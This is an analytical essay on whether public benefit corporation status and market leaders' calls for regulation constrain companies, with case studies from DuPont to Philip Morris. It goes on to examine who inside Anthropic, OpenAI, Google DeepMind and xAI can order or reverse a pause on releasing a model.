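Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, completed the process that Silverman had called untested. It listed in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a PBC on 1 February 2021, the first listed company to convert. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had agreed. Cooley PubCo's *Corporation converts to PBC* (2021) notes that some shares carried ten votes each. Those shares had about 52% of the votes, enough to pass the proposal alone. But if everyone voted and the owners of those shares were all in favour, about 98% of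 the ordinary shares must have backed it too.

Veeva's shareholders had little reason to object to its becoming a public benefit corporation. The company was very profitable, with net income of about $380 million that financial year. Its new charter committed it to making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs, which a successful software company would do anyway. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021) reported that daily operations would stay much the same. The mission was under no pressure, so the conversion shows only that investors will accept the form when it costs them almost nothing.

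### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben & Jerry's had stronger formal protection for its social mission than most PBCs. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect that mission and let Ben & Jerry's continue its charitable work. The two companies had no public break for two decades. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, which caused serious trouble for Unilever, and their relationship began to deteriorate.

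The independent directors sued Unilever in November 2024, accusing it of censoring statements about Gaza and Donald Trump and of removing a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In 2025 it transferred the brand to a new company, Magnum. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the independent board, lost her position that December.

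The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes the brand's charitable grants, also lost its funding and, in July 2026, its office. It will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). The owners say they had good reasons. Alfred (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*, reports that a Unilever audit found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls at the foundation. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal says the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights, and is suing them for defamation.

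On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' case and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he read the merger agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. They can still challenge new eligibility rules for directors and sue on their own behalf for missed payments.

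Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

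The protection in this case came from a contract. Ben & Jerry's is also a benefit corporation, but a law like Delaware's would not have helped, because only shareholders can sue under it and a wholly owned company's only shareholder is its owner. The independent board had a mission to protect, but it depended on the owner for money and, by the judge's reading, had no right to sue on the company's behalf when the owner appointed or removed directors. This point hardly depends on whether Magnum is right about Mittal and the foundation, because an owner with a bad case could have used the same powers.

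### Lemonade and Warby Parker

A company can keep its mission more easily when doing so costs little. The insurer Lemonade was a PBC when it listed in 2020. *Can capitalism change if company charters stay the same* (2021) reports that Lemonade gives the money left over after paying claims to charity, up to 40% of premiums, and that its legal status was not the main reason investors rushed to buy the shares. The promise costs Lemonade most in years with few claims, when it can best afford to give, and nothing in years when claims use up the money, so investors did not have to choose between this mission and the survival of the business.

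Warby Parker, which sells glasses, became a PBC only in 2021, shortly before its listing. It had long donated a pair for every pair sold, though Dorff and colleagues note that the donated glasses were a cheaper type. It did not need PBC status to run this programme, which was popular and helped to sell glasses. Anthropic's mission could be far more expensive, because holding back a single model might cost it billions of dollars in sales.

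### Whether the form is only branding

Sceptics think the status changes little besides a company's image. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Fisch and Davidoff Solomon find that the form requires a stated social purpose but otherwise leaves control in much the same hands as in an ordinary company. In an earlier draft, they asked whether a listed company could keep the benefits of the form now that shareholders can abandon it so easily. The stated purpose can also be so broad that a company could hardly run its business without meeting it. Laureate Education, a PBC that runs universities, promises "to produce a positive effect for society and students" by offering a range of courses (*PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022).

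Defenders reply that the form gives directors more freedom than ordinary company law to serve interests other than shareholders'. In Delaware, an ordinary company may help its staff, its town or the environment only if its main aim is to benefit shareholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Public Benefit Corporations?* (2016). A PBC's directors can treat such help as a goal in itself. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take this duty seriously will weigh all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit.

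How much this permission adds depends on the decision. An ordinary board that delayed a model for more testing would be fairly safe legally, because it could say that an accident would hurt the business, and courts rarely second-guess such judgements. But if the board gave rivals a valuable safety technique and never expected to get the money back, ordinary directors would have to invent a commercial reason, while a PBC's directors could say that the gift made AI safer for everyone.

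Benefit corporation status probably makes the most difference when somebody offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so high. A benefit corporation's board could have turned him down. This substantially protects a developer that fears what a careless owner might do with its models.

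Defenders of benefit corporation status are right that it is more than branding, but the protection they describe is for directors who already want to put the mission first. It does not force reluctant directors to do so or determine who chooses the board.

### A market as contested as AI

No PBC outside AI has led a market in which it could lose its position within months. The other listed PBCs are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, as ABC News notes. Veeva is the closest parallel, since it leads its market and is very profitable. But drug companies change their software slowly, so Veeva could delay a product by six months without losing most of its customers. Lemonade and Warby Parker have strong competitors, but neither leads its industry.

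Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, are both public benefit corporations, OpenAI since October 2025. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about an AI developer's sincerity from that status alone.

Musk's xAI, a frontier AI company, began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped the status by May 2024. Few people noticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025. Three months earlier, Sam Altman still cited xAI as an example when explaining why OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation. Anthropic could not drop the status so quietly, because a listed company must put such a change to a public shareholder vote.

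## Earlier market leaders that asked to be regulated

Because an AI company's legal status tells outsiders so little, many look at what it asks governments to do. Dominant companies were asking for limits on their own products long before AI, among them the chemical company DuPont, the cigarette maker Philip Morris and, more recently, Facebook. For each company, the relevant questions are how strong its market position was, what it asked for and what that would have cost its rivals, whether people believed it, and whether binding limits followed and worked. These three well-known cases can show what may happen when a market leader asks for rules, but not how often it happens, because requests that came to nothing are easily forgotten.

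### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nonflammable chemicals of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont's size gave it a large cost advantage over its rivals.

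In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it lobbied to delay any rules for two or three years. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, quotes the company's chairman dismissing the theory in 1975 as "a science fiction tale".

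Johnson Wax, a household products maker that bought CFCs, stopped using them in its aerosols in 1975 without waiting for the research, and other companies followed. The United States then banned most aerosol uses, while European governments let their own producers continue. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the global market as a result. The ban also left factories idle, and this spare capacity kept CFC prices flat for more than a decade. DuPont therefore had direct experience of a rule that bound only one country's companies.

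The pressure eased in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports lowered predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont's scientists had already identified several possible CFC substitutes, but the company stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale.

In 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried. Steed also believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits on emissions, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that substitutes could be on sale in about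 five years if governments or the market provided the incentive.

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. The substitutes were hard to make, which would shut out small producers, especially in developing countries. The large European producers also stood to gain from the switch, but they suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to exploit it. Most buyers had little reason to resist. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs (figures invented for illustration), a tenfold price rise would add $18, or less than 4%, to the refrigerator's price.

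In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. By the Clinton White House's account, it froze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998, with ten extra years for developing countries that used few CFCs. DuPont supported the treaty but still opposed a complete ban. When three senators reminded the company of its old promise in early 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, an international panel had just found that ozone over some populated parts of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969.

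Scholars disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise that CFCs had become barely profitable and that a treaty would create a market for expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to make. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, mainly credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with persuading both DuPont and the American government. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that the company's management was consistent throughout, so new managers do not explain the change.

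The timing helps to separate these explanations. DuPont had known about substitutes, and had earned poor profits on CFCs, since the late 1970s, yet it shelved its research on them when political pressure eased. The prospect of selling substitutes therefore cannot explain on its own why the company changed its position in 1986 and again in 1988. New science and the threat of regulation explain the dates much better. DuPont could afford to change its position because it could switch to selling substitutes, and because CFC sales of $600 million a year were only about 2% of its revenue.

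The change still involved some risk. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent more than $75 million on substitutes in 1988 and 1989, the largest such effort in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* noted that if DuPont's compound failed its safety tests, the company could lose its advantage to rivals.

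Environmental groups welcomed the 1988 decision without much warmth. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, called it a late conversion, though better than none. But the decision mattered whatever DuPont's motives were. Once the largest producer had conceded that substitutes were feasible, other producers could hardly claim otherwise, and regulators had a much stronger case for a ban. Falkner calls this "technological power", because governments depended on the companies to tell them what was practical. Two of the other four American producers soon said they would leave the business too, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

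In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and they later brought the date forward for rich countries. Since then, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped from the regulation it had helped to start, because it could not control how its customers and Congress responded. Electronics companies, which bought its most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

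### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, and its Marlboro brand had about 42% of the market in 2009. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. That same year Philip Morris began calling for FDA regulation.

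Philip Morris's private reasons for seeking regulation are unusually well documented, because a 1998 settlement with 46 states forced the tobacco companies to publish internal documents. McDaniel and Malone (2005) analysed about 3,000 of them in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. In March 2001 a senior executive, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris look like a normal, legitimate company again. Its bad reputation was hurting its share price, its political influence and staff morale. The company also thought some regulation was inevitable, and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of the day than from a later Democratic one.

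In Philip Morris's own poll, telling people that the company supported FDA regulation cut the share with an unfavourable opinion of it from 50% to 35%. The company also ran 12 focus groups to find out which explanation for this support people would believe. Participants found business reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, more plausible than moral ones, so the company built its public message largely around stability and predictability. A company can thus admit self-interest as a calculated way to seem honest, so the admission is not proof of candour.

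In early 2000 the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill any bill that removed its protection against certain lawsuits. The table compares some of its other aims from around 2001, as McDaniel and Malone describe them, with the law Congress passed in 2009.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on 25% of the packet | Required large picture warnings on the front and back |
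| Words such as "light" | Keep them | Banned them unless the FDA approved |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it completely | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Products sold as less harmful | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged them by the effect on the whole population |

Philip Morris lost on three of these four points and still endorsed the law. One likely reason is that the law would hurt its rivals more. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win over Marlboro's customers. The law also let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without the approval that new ones would need. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris by preserving a market it already led.

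R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and other rivals opposed the law and later challenged it in court. Their opposition seems to support the theory, described earlier, that a dominant firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs. It was also useful to Philip Morris in a way that outsiders could not see. One of the company's lawyers told a member of Congress that the opposition was "actually a good thing", because it would stop people from thinking the bill was pro-tobacco. Competitors' opposition is therefore poor evidence that a leader is making a sacrifice.

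Health campaigners were divided. Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), which discusses an almost identical earlier bill, reports that a lobbyist for the American Lung Association was cynical at first but came to believe that the company's aims had really changed. One tobacco researcher suggested calling the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". The main health charities supported an earlier bill alongside Philip Morris in 2004, then demanded that the company stop calling itself their partner. They had judged the bill on its contents and did not need to trust the company.

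The results have been mixed. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to less than 12% in 2022, but it was already falling, and higher taxes and the spread of e-cigarettes also contributed. Lawsuits kept the picture warnings off packets for at least fifteen years. When the ban on "light" took effect in 2010, manufacturers replaced the word with colours. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, for example, and more than 90% of smokers in a later survey could still easily identify their usual brand. The law's ban on flavours exempted menthol. The FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

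Marlboro still had about 42% of the market in 2023. Critics of the law had predicted that it would keep its share, though customer loyalty might have produced the same result without the law. Weiss (2024) argues in *The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy* that anti-smoking groups, rather than the industry, came to dominate the agency's policy. If so, Philip Morris helped create a regulator that its opponents came to influence more than it did.

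### Facebook and the rules of the internet

By 2019 more than two billion people used Facebook every month, and only Google sold more online advertising. But Facebook's reputation had suffered badly since 2018, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users without their permission. In March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an article in *The Washington Post* asking governments for new rules on harmful content, political advertising, privacy, and the right of users to move their data to another service.

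Of these proposals, easier transfer of data could help a smaller service attract Facebook's users, but rules on harmful content would favour Facebook, because it already employed thousands of moderators and few start-ups could. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2018 that a large company can often comply with regulation more easily than a small one. He also wanted other countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect that year. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg later found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as those that place advertisements or count visitors, by 15% for European visitors in the week after the regulation took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and Facebook and Google gained market share. Most of the effect had faded by the end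 of the year, but it lasted in advertising, on which both companies depend.

Within days of Zuckerberg's call for regulation, Britain's privacy regulator, Elizabeth Denham, said she now expected Facebook to reconsider its appeal against a £500,000 fine over Cambridge Analytica. Facebook kept up the appeal for another six months, then agreed to pay without admitting liability. Its revenue that year was about $70 billion, so dropping the appeal at once would have shown good faith at very little cost. When Zuckerberg took his ideas on content rules to Brussels in February 2020, the European commissioner Thierry Breton said they did not go far enough.

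Congress passed none of the four kinds of rule in the next five years. The European Union passed two laws in 2022 that put the heaviest duties on the largest platforms. One of them lets users move their data more easily, as Zuckerberg had proposed. But Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, did not welcome the laws. In January 2025 Zuckerberg accused Europe of institutionalising censorship and said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that put pressure on American companies. In April the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept personalised advertising or pay a fee, and Meta compared the Commission's demands to a tariff.

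It is too early to say how well the European laws work. These events also do not prove that Zuckerberg was insincere in 2019, since a person can want regulation and object to a particular law. But Meta's response to a law that would change its main source of income is much better evidence of what the company wanted than Zuckerberg's article was.

### What carries over to AI

All three companies asked for regulation when they already expected it or were under heavy public pressure. A leader's request in those circumstances probably influences the form of the rules more than whether they are adopted. This is one more reason to judge Anthropic's legislative proposals by their details, and to watch what the company does if lawmakers make them stricter.

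The DuPont case is a reason not to reject a proposal just because its author would profit. DuPont's European rivals suspected a commercial motive and were at least partly right, but DuPont was also right that unlimited growth in CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Measurements over Antarctica confirmed the link between chlorine and ozone loss soon after governments signed the treaty. The case also suggests that a market leader is most useful when it can tell governments what is technically possible. If the largest AI companies showed that they could test every model thoroughly before release at a reasonable cost, other developers would find it harder to call such a rule unworkable, even if they distrusted the leaders' motives.

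In other ways, AI is a much harder case than CFCs. DuPont could give up one product and sell a more expensive one to many of the same customers. An AI company that accepts a limit on capabilities has no safer substitute of equal value to sell. Some customers might pay extra for a model with an official safety licence, but many would miss the more capable one. DuPont also risked only about 2% of its revenue, while frontier models are almost all of Anthropic's business.

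Foreign competition is also a bigger obstacle to regulating AI than it was to regulating CFCs. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials made sure its terms gave European producers no advantage. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and governments later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. An AI developer in a country that refuses to join an agreement can offer its model over the internet or publish the weights, and customs officers cannot stop either.

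AI may also cause a different kind of harm from ozone-depleting chemicals. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total quantity of these chemicals released, so a treaty that covered 90% of production would have prevented most of it. The worst AI accident might come from a single careless developer, so a rule that bound nine companies out of ten could leave much of the danger in place. Scientists could also measure the loss of ozone over Antarctica years before it did its worst damage. AI companies and governments may not get such a clear warning, and without one, a market leader that asks for strict limits has to persuade people of a danger they cannot yet see.

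## Who inside an AI company can order it to hold back

A company that asks governments for limits can also limit itself, if someone inside it can order it to hold back and no one else can quickly reverse the order. In an ordinary company, the chief executive makes such decisions, the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board, so an expensive pause would last only as long as investors tolerated it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to change this by letting people with no stake in the profits choose most or all of the directors.

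### Anthropic's five classes of share

Public investors buy Anthropic's Class A shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes four other classes that separate voting rights from financial rights in different ways.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
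| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders win every such vote if they agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the prospectus's warning that other investors will usually be unable to change the result. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company, so their voting power is about five times their stake. They would keep that voting power even if they gave away 98%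 of their shares, and issuing new stock does not dilute it.

A majority of the remaining founders has to agree on how to use the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes, so investors in effect decide. As founders leave, fewer people decide how to use the share, and when three remain, two of them can control the general vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders.

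Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders. A month later, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

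### How the trust could stop a model

If the trustees thought Anthropic should hold back a model and Dario Amodei disagreed, they could not give the order themselves. The prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen. If those directors refused, the trust could replace them, and the new majority could order Amodei to hold the model back, or dismiss him.

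*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. It probably does so through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trust time to act. But selling access to a new model over the internet may not count as transferring it. If it doesn't, the trustees could learn of a release no earlier than the directors do.

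The prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, left the judgement to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. A release therefore goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and the trust would have to take several steps to do so.

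Its majority on the board is also weaker than it sounds. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, which means a majority of all board seats, filled or vacant. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up most of the board. The business ethics scholar Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

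In May one of the trust's four appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. In early October, loops reported that the trust had still not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others (Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties, so for more than four months he would have prevailed if the board had split along those lines. Directors don't have to vote in blocs, and the trust could have filled the seat at any time. But the trust exists to be ready for an emergency, and it left itself without a working majority while the company was preparing to go public.

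### The trustees

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine leads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on the whole structure.

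These trustees have established reputations and little obvious reason to flatter a technology company, but none has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on how to keep AI systems under human control. He left in 2024, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls Anthropic's main rival.

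A trustee without technical training can ask good questions but has to rely on someone else to judge the answers. If the trustees rely on management for this, they will seldom have grounds to overrule it. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has promised to admit, could advise the trustees independently if they reported to the trust as well as to the company.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so ordinarily only their fellow trustees can remove them. Kevin Frazier calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee.

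As far as the public knows, the trust has used its voting power only to appoint directors. The trust may have influenced decisions in private, since its trustees also advise the company. But outsiders have not seen it remove a director or stop a release, so they don't know what would happen if it tried.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it also gave shareholders a way around it. The company's lawyers explained the design in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees could change the trust's powers by agreement with the shareholders or, for the first few years, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change them without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and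 a firm commitment mattered more.

Critics noticed the failsafe at once. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. If a few large investors could do this by themselves, the trust could act only with their permission. The critic then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that it contained the voting thresholds for changing the trust's provisions. The critic was mildly reassured to find nothing worse, but wrote that the concerns "all still stand in some form".

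By October 2026 the charter no longer offered a way to bypass the trustees. As loops reports, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public. The lawyers' 2023 account lists the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders as able to enforce that agreement in court, but not the people whom a careless release might harm.

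The listing shifted the power to overrule the trust from investors towards insiders. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders vote through their Class F share and the employees through Class E, which covers a set of specified protections. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Overruling presumably means changing the trust's powers, since neither group votes on individual models.

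Investors have lost most of their influence over the trust. Class A shares can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, so no supermajority of that vote is possible without the founders. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a Harvard paper about bodies that guard a company's mission. In it, Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The new shares largely address that criticism, unless the trust agreement counts votes differently.

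A trust that investors can abolish is weak when restraint costs money, but giving that power to founders and staff makes the trust weak when the people building the models are sure they are right. The need for employees' votes is an obstacle, because many of them joined Anthropic for its caution and might refuse to strip the trust of its powers. But they also own shares and would lose money in a long pause. At OpenAI in 2023, employees overturned a board's decision without having any formal vote.

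### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power than Anthropic's trustees have ever had. A non-profit board controlled the whole company, and investors had no say in who sat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

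Nobody had a legal right to reverse the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to use its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

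The directors could either give way or keep control of an organisation with no staff. Four days after his dismissal, Altman agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

A later independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of what would happen if a board ordered a pause because a model was dangerous. A board that could point to a specific danger might win over more of the staff, and these directors explained themselves badly. But the staff's threat to leave would still put pressure on the board, even on a director who cared only about safety, since engineers who move to a competitor can build the same model there with less oversight. In their letter, employees complained that the board had said the company's destruction "would be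 consistent with the mission". The board could have been right in principle, but it had no way to destroy the company without handing its most valuable parts to Microsoft.

Anthropic's trust would face a similar threat. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, would be glad to hire its researchers and wouldn't need voting shares to do so.

### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

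In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. An earlier plan would have limited it mainly to charitable grants, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated stronger terms. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

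This is a clearer power to say no than anything in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, but it belongs to the company's board. OpenAI's committee is part of the foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders. Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

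Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To intervene, the committee has to oppose a decision that he or his designee has already made. Its members will also remember that the last directors who confronted Altman lost their seats.

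The foundation has one advantage over Anthropic's trust because public officials negotiated its powers and have a continuing interest in them. California published its agreement with OpenAI, while Anthropic kept the trust's agreement private for at least three years. But public supervision may not be permanent. An expert interviewed by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made a share sale difficult.

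### Google, xAI and the comparison

Two other developers show what happens without a separate body of this kind. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single corporation to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged the laboratory with its own AI research group in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI quietly dropped its status as a public benefit corporation and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

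| Company | Who can order a pause | Who can block or reverse it | Who can remove those who decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board; founders and employees can also overrule the trust behind it | The trust, for most directors; the founders, for the rest |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the board or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation, if its committee gave the order; otherwise the board | The foundation |
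| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive or Google's management | Google's management | The board of Google's parent company, which Google's founders can elect |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Nobody without Musk's consent |

A researcher at any of these companies could refuse to work on a model they thought was too dangerous, but could not stop it. Only OpenAI has given a named group outside senior management the explicit power to halt a particular release.

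### Why lawyers expect the mission to erode

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company can abandon principles that most of its shareholders hold, a process they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares are each worth $100 with an expensive safety programme and $110 without it. A bidder who intends to scrap the programme offers $105 a share. One of the 10,000 shareholders believes the programme prevents harm that she would pay $50 to avoid. If the shareholders voted on the programme itself, she would vote to keep it. But her decision to sell has perhaps one chance in 10,000 of determining whether the bid succeeds, so she weighs half a cent of harm against a $5 profit and sells, as do all the other shareholders.

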